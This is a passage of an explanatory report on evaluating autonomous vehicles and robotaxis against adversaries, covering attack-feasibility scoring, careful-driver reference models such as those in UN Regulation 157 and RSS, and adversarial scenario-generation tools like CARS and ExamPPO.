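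The number of attempts an attack needs affects its score through elapsed time, which also depends on how quickly the adversary can try again. If an attack needs 50 attempts, an adversary with his own copy of the software and a simulator that takes an hour per run finishes in about two days, which scores 1 point. If he has to mount a printed sign and wait for a robotaxi, and manages two tries a day, he needs 25 days, which scores 4 points. At three tries a week, he needs about 17 weeks, which scores 17 points.

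### Three attacks rated

The ratings below are illustrations, not published scores. Each attack has one row for the person who discovers it and another for someone who copies it.

| Attack | Person | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in front of a car | Discoverer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| | Imitator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
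| Placing roadside objects | Discoverer | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| | Imitator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Altering a sign | Discoverer | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low |
| | Imitator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | High |

The discoverer of the roadside-object attack is an expert who takes up to six months to build a search tool and find a fault in open-source software. If the software were a company's secret, the knowledge score might be 7, which would bring the total to 31. The imitator only needs to know which objects to use and where to put them. The discoverer of the sign attack also needs a camera and a test rig. The imitator takes a finished file to a print shop.

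These totals are sensitive to the time estimate. If the expert with the roadside objects needs only a month, the total falls from 24 to 11 and the rating rises from low to high. The 13-point step between one month and six months is the largest on the scale.

### Discoverers and imitators

Publication can cut the effort sharply in real cases too. Breier and Hou rated four attacks on vehicle electronics, once for the first attacker and once for a follower who has the published procedure. The largest change was for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip while it checks its software. It scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker and 11 (high) for the follower. Both need the same equipment and access, and the whole drop comes from elapsed time, which falls from up to six months to up to a week. Two other attacks fell from 14 points to 8. Reading data through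 an unprotected port fell only from 4 to 3, because it was already easy.

Breier and Hou estimated the scores from published attacks, so the size of the shift is plausible but not measured. In the electromagnetic case, the follower still has to be an expert, because he must find the right position and timing again for each target. Printed patterns may be similar, because an alteration made for one network often fails on another. An imitator who faces a different car might have to repeat much of the discoverer's work.

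Smartcard evaluators score the effort to develop an attack separately from the effort to repeat it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't rate the discoverer and the follower separately. Breier and Hou recommend rating a vehicle attack by the follower's effort, unless there is evidence that each new target needs fresh work, because vehicles stay on the road for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. This seems right for robotaxis too, since a short video may be enough to teach an imitator. The discoverer's score is still worth reporting because it indicates how long the developer may have before imitators appear, and it becomes relevant again once an update removes the weakness.

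An easier attack can make a harder one irrelevant. In Breier and Hou's terms, one attack dominates another if it can cause all the same harm and is no harder on any of the five factors. Standing in front of a car is no harder than placing boxes beside the road, but it doesn't dominate placing the boxes, because the attacker has to stay there while the cameras record him, whereas the boxes can hold the car until someone moves them. Taking down a stop sign more plausibly dominates printing a pattern on it, at least for a car that relies on its camera. An evaluator who worries about the pattern should first check what the car does when the sign is missing.

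### When raters disagree

Two careful analysts can score the same attack differently. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the industry by Greiner and colleagues, who found that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute inconsistent results in manual threat analysis generally to bias and subjective assumptions. They add that scoring standards can vary between regions, companies and even products.

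Their remedy is a system of language-model agents that scores each factor, gives a short reason and looks up how experts scored similar cases. This should make ratings more uniform, but if the experts shared a mistaken habit, the system would probably repeat it. The team compared the system with human experts on diagrams of possible attack routes, so the comparison isn't evidence that its scores are right.

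There seems to be no good figure for how much raters differ. Breier and Hou didn't measure this for their own method and left it to future work. An evaluator can at least have two people rate each attack independently and publish all five scores with the reasons, so that readers can see whether a rating of "low" depends on someone's guess about whether the attack takes six months.

### A scale made for hacking

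The five factors come from the security evaluation of computer products and are awkward to apply to attacks by a person on the street. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) had to change them to rate published attacks on vehicle cameras, including stickers and printed images. They dropped elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit hardware properties, so the factor lost its usual meaning. They redefined the window of opportunity as distance, so an attack that works from up to 100 metres away scores 0 and one that works only within 10 centimetres scores 10.

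Distance is a reasonable choice for cameras, but the changes have side effects. The team removed a factor worth up to 19 points but kept the same rating bands, which makes attacks look easier. It also gave 11 points to any attack that requires full knowledge of the model, even if anyone can download that model. The discoverer of the altered sign, who scores 28 in the table above, would score 22 on this scale if the attack works from up to 10 metres: 6 for expertise, 11 for knowledge, 1 for distance and 4 for equipment.

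Breier and Hou show that the other two example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 rate every attack that needs physical access as having very low feasibility. A rater who put the man at the bumper in that category would conclude that one of the easiest attacks on a robotaxi is among the least feasible. Breier and Hou don't claim that their own method covers attacks on the street, and they say that attacks on sensors need a separate interpretation.

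Even the standard points scale has no factor for what limits an adversary on foot. It gives 8 points for several experts but nothing for several laymen, although five people can surround a car and one can't. It also leaves out the adversary's risk of injury or arrest and how long he has to stay. Attacks that need no special skill all score 0 to 2 points, in a band that runs to 13. If a man can hold the car for ten minutes with one planner, but another planner reverses away after one minute, the attack scores 0 against both. To compare such planners, an evaluator should report how many people it takes to hold the car, for how many minutes, and how often they succeed.

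## Deciding which worst cases count against the vehicle

A low effort score means an attack is easy, but the vehicle may still have handled it well. An adversary without limits can always cause a crash, however good the planner is, so a collision count alone is little evidence of a bad planner. Limits on the adversary, such as the rules for ACERO's hostile driver, rule out some of these crashes, but even a lawful lane change can leave a car no room to stop.

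The evaluator therefore needs to know what a careful and competent driver would have done. To find out, the evaluator replays the encounter with a model of such a driver, called the reference driver, in control of the tested car and the adversary moving exactly as before. The collision is attributable to the tested car if the reference driver avoids it, but not if the reference driver also crashes.

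### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The best-known reference drivers come from UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without a human driving. The 2021 text, reprinted by the legal database Lexploria, forbids these systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) offers two driver models in an annex for deciding which collisions are preventable, both of which can brake but not steer.

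Performance model 1 responds to a cut-in in fixed steps. The response begins once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Assessing the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and braking starts 0.75 seconds after that. The brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), brakes in proportion to the danger. It calculates two risk scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when the car could not stop comfortably if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and the critical score rises when the current speeds would soon lead to a collision. If only the proactive score is above zero, the model multiplies it by the comfortable braking rate of 4 metres per second squared. If the critical score is above zero, the model brakes at between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, so a critical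 score of 0.5 gives 5.

The annex covers three situations: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. None involves a pedestrian. UNECE also expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that the modeled drivers can't, so the reference driver is a minimum standard.

Regulators have since extended the general idea to driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted these rules on 24 June. According to UN News (2026), they require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. To apply that standard to an adversary on a city street, an evaluator needs a reference driver who can handle pedestrians, and Regulation 157 doesn't supply one.

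### The same crash under four references

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a person steps out 28 metres ahead and stays there. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds covers 10.4 metres before braking. Braking at 7.6 metres per second squared takes another 12.7 metres, so the car stops after about 23 metres, 5 metres before the person. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 20.8 metres before braking and needs 33.5 metres to stop, so she hits the person at about 33 km/h.

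If the tested car also hits the pedestrian, the collision is attributable under the quicker reference but not the slower one. The table also includes the two models from Regulation 157, although the regulation doesn't apply them to pedestrians.

| Reference driver | Delay before braking | Braking (m/s²) | Distance to stop | Person at 28 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reaction | 0.75 s | 7.6 at once | 23.1 m | Avoids him |
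| Slow reaction | 1.5 s | 7.6 at once | 33.5 m | Hits him |
| Performance model 1 | 1.15 s | 7.6 after 0.6 s | 32.7 m | Hits him |
| FSM | 0.75 s | 6 after about 0.5 s | 29.7 m | Hits him |

An evaluator who used the regulation's 0.75-second delay and 7.6 m/s² deceleration but left out the other delays would hold the vehicle to a standard nearly 10 metres stricter than performance model 1. The evaluator should therefore choose the reference and write down all its values before the first run.

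The result also depends on the speed at which the replay begins. At 40 km/h, even the slow driver would stop in 24.8 metres and avoid the person. If the person was standing at the kerb beforehand, a careful driver might well have slowed down. A replay that starts when the person steps out gives the reference driver the tested car's speed, so a collision might not count against a car that was going too fast.

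It's also unclear how well the official models represent careful drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied both models to 38 near-crashes in which a vehicle had cut in front of a real driver, and both behaved rather differently from the humans. One generally braked later and crashed in three cases where the humans hadn't. Under that model, a crash in those three cases wouldn't count against an automated car. But near-crashes by definition include only cases where the human avoided a collision, so the sample can't show how often the models avoid crashes that real drivers don't.

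### Safety envelopes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is based on distances instead of reactions. It defines an envelope, the minimum distance a car must keep from others at their current speeds. Under RSS, a car is not to blame for a crash if it keeps to its envelope and responds properly when someone else breaks it.

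For two cars in line, the envelope assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as it can, and that the car behind may accelerate during its response time before braking at a guaranteed minimum rate. If both are travelling at 50 km/h, and the car behind accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 4, it needs 40.6 metres to stop. The car ahead brakes at 8 and stops in 12.1 metres. The minimum gap is the difference, 28.5 metres.

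*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five rules of RSS: keep a safe distance ahead, keep a safe distance to the side, don't seize the right of way in an unclear situation, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a foreseeable crash even if this breaks another rule, as long as it creates no new hazard. The right-of-way rule is especially useful against adversaries, because a car with the legal right of way can still be at fault for driving into someone who has plainly gone first.

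### What counts as foreseeable

An envelope depends on what the other road user might do. If the car ahead could brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the minimum gap would grow from 28.5 to 30.9 metres. The IEEE 2846 standard lists the kinds of assumption a developer must make about other road users, such as their highest speed, hardest braking and longest reaction time.

In an overview of the draft standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Lawbreaking can qualify, since the junction scenarios include drivers who ignore a signal and pedestrians who cross against one. The overview gives each limit as a symbol without a number, and a separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose the numbers.

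The choice of limit makes a large difference. The overview's table of published pedestrian speeds gives a maximum of 1.8 metres per second for walking in a laboratory, 4.6 for jaywalkers in one study and 12.4 for a running jaywalker in another, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. At 1.8 metres per second, someone standing 2 metres from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches it in 1.1 seconds, while the car covers 15 metres. At 4.6 metres per second, the car covers only 6 metres in the time the person takes to reach its path. A car designed for the highest figure would have to pass every pedestrian in the city very slowly.

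Deliberate interference can meet IEEE's definition once somebody has recorded enough of it. By late November, the man in Denver had made enough attempts to give a measurable rate of occurrence. Before his first attempt there was no rate to measure, but trapping a car with cones was just as possible. An evaluator who waits for a measurable rate will always count an attack only after adversaries have used it, so for simple attacks that anyone could copy, it seems better to ask whether the attack is "credible".

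### Searching for avoidable crashes

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, published in May 2026, combines a reference driver with a search for hostile manoeuvres. Its tool, CARS, starts from recorded traffic and turns one nearby vehicle into the adversary. A classifier scores every surrounding vehicle ten times a second on 13 measurements, including its distance, heading and closing speed. Another vehicle takes over as the adversary only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, which happened in 12–16% of runs.

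A diffusion model then controls the adversary's driving. The team first trained it on recorded traffic to drive plausibly, then refined it by trial and error, rewarding it for closing in on the tested car and for hitting it, with a small penalty for taking time. The team presents CARS as aiming for attributable collisions, but the reward formula doesn't include the reference driver. CARS uses the reference driver afterwards to sort the collisions it has found.

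On nuScenes, a dataset of driving recorded in Boston and Singapore, CARS produced 408 collisions. The team judged each collision by the FSM, RSS and CC-JP, a Japanese careful-driver model.

| Reference | Share of collisions attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|
| FSM | 88.7% |
| CC-JP | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of them | 2.2% |

For the other 24%, or about 98 collisions, the result depends on which reference the evaluator chooses. If a developer disputes that choice, 73.8% is the safest figure to quote. The most damaging evidence is probably the 129 collisions that the FSM avoided with no more than comfortable braking.

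The team compared CARS with two earlier tools, STRIVE and SafeSim, and with Bezier-CAT, a simple rule-based method. It also tested a reduced version of CARS whose diffusion model represents a single pattern of driving at each step instead of a mixture of eight. The last column counts the attributable collisions in which the adversary stayed within set limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

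| Tool | Attributable under FSM | Number attributable | Number within physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 30 | 3 |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 13 | 0 |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 121 | 0 |
| CARS, single pattern | 45.2% | 28 | 7 |
| CARS | 88.7% | 362 | 352 |

CARS is clearly ahead, although its margin over SafeSim is uncertain. SafeSim's 44.8% comes from only 29 collisions, so its true rate could be from about 26% to 64%. The result in the last column is more impressive, because a crash with a car that moves in impossible ways is not evidence of fault.

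Feints need an additional check. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) describe an adversary who wants to turn left while appearing not to. If the search adjusts only his approach, he may end up where he can no longer make the turn. The tested car would then be correct to predict that he won't turn left, so it would not have been deceived. Their method therefore keeps both the approach and the later manoeuvre physically possible.

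To compare vehicles, an evaluator needs the number of attributable collisions per test, with the same adversary and the same starting scenes. The share of collisions that are attributable describes how useful the search's collisions are as evidence, and a high share doesn't mean that the tested car is bad. Suppose car A crashes in 100 of 1,000 tests and 80 of the crashes are attributable, while car B crashes in 10 of 1,000 and all 10 are attributable. B's share is 100% and A's is 80%, but B is much better because it has 10 attributable collisions and A has 80.

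### Where the replay goes wrong

Without retraining, CARS reached 76.4% attribution under the FSM on recorded Chinese motorway traffic, but only 57.5% on a German roundabout. Some of the other 42.5% of roundabout crashes may have been avoidable, because the reference driver has to follow the tested car's path and can only brake, while a real driver could steer away or wait before entering. The FSM, as the team used it, also doesn't brake for a vehicle that is still partly alongside. Vehicles often meet at an angle on a roundabout, so the 57.5% probably leaves out some crashes that an ordinary driver would have prevented.

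The team gives a short proof that the 88.7% on nuScenes is a lower bound on the share of preventable collisions. A collision is preventable if a driver could avoid it by braking alone. Allowing steering as well can only add preventable collisions, so the true share can't be lower.

The argument is logically sound, but the replay may not match it. At each moment, the replay takes the tested car's speed in the original run and subtracts the speed the reference driver has lost by braking. If the tested car was already braking, the replay adds the two decelerations together. If the car braked at 3 metres per second squared and the reference driver at 6, the replayed car would slow at 9, which is beyond the FSM's limit. The replay could then avoid a crash that the reference driver alone would not, and the crash would wrongly count against the tested car. The published figures don't show how often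 this happened. An evaluator can avoid the problem by starting the reference driver at the car's speed when the danger begins and letting it alone control the speed from then on.

The experiments also leave out some of the adversaries who matter most to robotaxis. CARS uses one hostile vehicle at a time and no pedestrians or cyclists. The team expects pedestrians and cyclists to need different physical limits and different rules of responsibility.

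### Adjusting how hostile the adversary is

CARS always tries to cause a crash, whereas many real adversaries only want to be a nuisance. Guo and colleagues built ExamPPO, a tool in which the evaluator sets the other driver's hostility with an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees. The hostile driver learns by trial and error to maximise this reward:

reward = sin(α) × disruption + cos(α) × own progress + terms for collisions and leaving the road

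Disruption includes slowing the tested car down, staying close to it, braking hard near it and blocking its path. The five test levels use angles of 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81 degrees. At 9 degrees, disruption has a weight of 0.16 and progress has a weight of 0.99. At 81 degrees, these weights are reversed. The driver loses a point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 but gains a point for one at levels 3 to 5.

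The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision at a junction without signals.

| Planner | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Learned, without memory | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Learned, with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

Guo and colleagues consider the planner with memory the most robust, but in their results the rule-based planner crashed less and finished more of its journeys at each of the three lower levels. A 30% collision rate at level 1, where the other driver is trying not to collide, is much more worrying than a 98% rate at level 5.

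The top two levels don't distinguish between the planners, because all three nearly always fail. It isn't clear that they should have succeeded. At level 4 the hostile car lingers in the tested car's lane, and at level 5 it almost stops there. A careful driver would stop for a car that has been blocking the lane for several seconds, but perhaps not for one that pulled in at the last moment. ExamPPO counts a decision failure when the tested car doesn't yield to a driver who has the right of way, but it doesn't replay the encounter with a reference driver. If it did, an evaluator could report the level of hostility at which collisions attributable to the tested car begin, which would be more useful than the collision rate.

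### Pedestrians who mean no harm

Some encounters are dangerous even when nobody is hostile. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, simulated 100 pedestrians with imperfect perception, different walking speeds and some randomness in their decisions. Each started 2 metres from the kerb at a zebra crossing while a car approached at 30 km/h. For each pedestrian, a search looked for the most dangerous starting time, with the car between 6 and 18 seconds away. It scored each run by the time between the first road user passing the point where the two paths crossed and the second reaching it.

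At their worst timing, eight of the 100 people had a margin below 1.5 seconds. Even these eight were in danger only some of the time, because the same person sometimes decided differently under the same conditions. An evaluator who simulated one average pedestrian would probably have missed the problem.

Wang and colleagues then adjusted the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop. They did this separately with the eight risky encounters, eight random ones, and a rule-based "jaywalker" who may dash out, freeze or turn back. They tested each version on the 100 human-like pedestrians and counted braking above 2.5 metres per second squared as sudden.

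| Encounters used to adjust the car | Smallest margin | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Rule-based jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

They conclude that exaggerated adversaries make a car too cautious. The extra sudden braking supports this, but the car loses only a quarter of a second per encounter. The comparison also favours the setting derived from the eight risky encounters, because those eight are among the 100 in the final test. Nobody in that test dashed or froze on purpose, so the results don't show which setting would do best against someone who did.

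The human-like model is most useful as a minimum requirement. A developer can argue about whether a car should cope with a jaywalker who doubles back in the middle of the road, but would find it much harder to excuse a car that endangers people who are merely slow or indecisive at a zebra crossing.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Reference drivers come from work on ordinary traffic, where unavoidable crashes are rare and nobody chooses when they happen, but an adversary can choose. Suppose a man waits behind a parked van and pushes a shopping trolley out 15 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. Even the quick reference driver would hit it at about 40 km/h, so the collision isn't attributable to the car. But if he can do this every evening, passengers may get hurt every evening, which matters to them even if a careful human would have crashed too.

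The main reply is that the test has to measure the vehicle, not the attacker. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios* takes this position and treats a crash as weak evidence of a fault if the reference driver also crashes. If hitting the trolley counted as a failure, every planner would fail, and developers might respond by making cars creep past every parked van.

The reply is convincing as a rule for passing or failing a vehicle, but it's a poor reason to delete the crash from the results, partly because how the car crashes still matters. A planner that reacts in 0.2 seconds would hit the trolley at about 10 km/h, and one that takes 1.5 seconds would hit it at the full 50 km/h. A rule based only on whether the reference driver also crashed would treat them alike. The evaluator can also compare impact speeds and penalize a car that hits the trolley much harder than the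 reference driver does.

"Unavoidable" also means only that a driver could not avoid the crash from that speed and position. At 30 km/h the quick reference driver stops in under 11 metres and never reaches the trolley. Slowing to 30 km/h past every van would be excessive, but it would be sensible on a street where the man has struck twice that week. The company can also send its cars another way. It is probably best to keep two lists. One is for attributable collisions, which count against the vehicle. The other is for unavoidable collisions that an adversary can repeat, and it goes to whoever is responsible for the service, with an estimate of the effort these collisions require and the harm they do.

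None of these reference drivers helps when someone has trapped the car, because a driver who can only brake would never leave either. The definition of the protected decision therefore has to include when the car should drive away.

### What a search shows and what a proof shows

A search runs the real driving software, but it can't rule out manoeuvres it didn't try. A proof can cover every manoeuvre within stated limits, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the car.

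Suppose two cars are travelling in line at 50 km/h, and the car ahead never brakes harder than 10 m/s², which IEEE says is the limit German rules allow a developer to assume. The car ahead needs at least 9.6 metres to stop. The car behind reacts within 0.75 seconds, brakes at 7.6 m/s² and stops in 23.1 metres. If the gap is more than 13.5 metres, this calculation rules out a collision whether the driver ahead brakes once, pumps the pedal or does something no tester has thought of, which no number of simulated runs could do.

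A hostile driver can look for situations that the proof's assumptions don't cover. For example, if he swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary car just in front of him, the car behind needs more than 23 metres instead of 13.5. The proof still holds, because it covered only braking.

The proof also assumes that the car knows where everyone is. On its page about IEEE 2846, IEEE's working group notes that formal models of safe driving can be verified, but that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction. The standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. Autoware's crash into the police car in ACERO's tests came from an error in perception or prediction, so a correct proof about braking distances would not have prevented it.

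An evaluator can use the proof and the search to check each other. The limits in the proof define a range for the search, and IEEE describes this use in an annex to the standard. A collision inside that range means that the software doesn't behave like the model, perhaps because it reacts in 1.2 seconds instead of 0.75. The evaluator can then widen the range to see how quickly the car becomes unsafe. With a gap of 15 metres, the car behind avoids the crash if it reacts within 0.86 seconds, so reacting just 0.11 seconds later than the model assumes uses up the margin.
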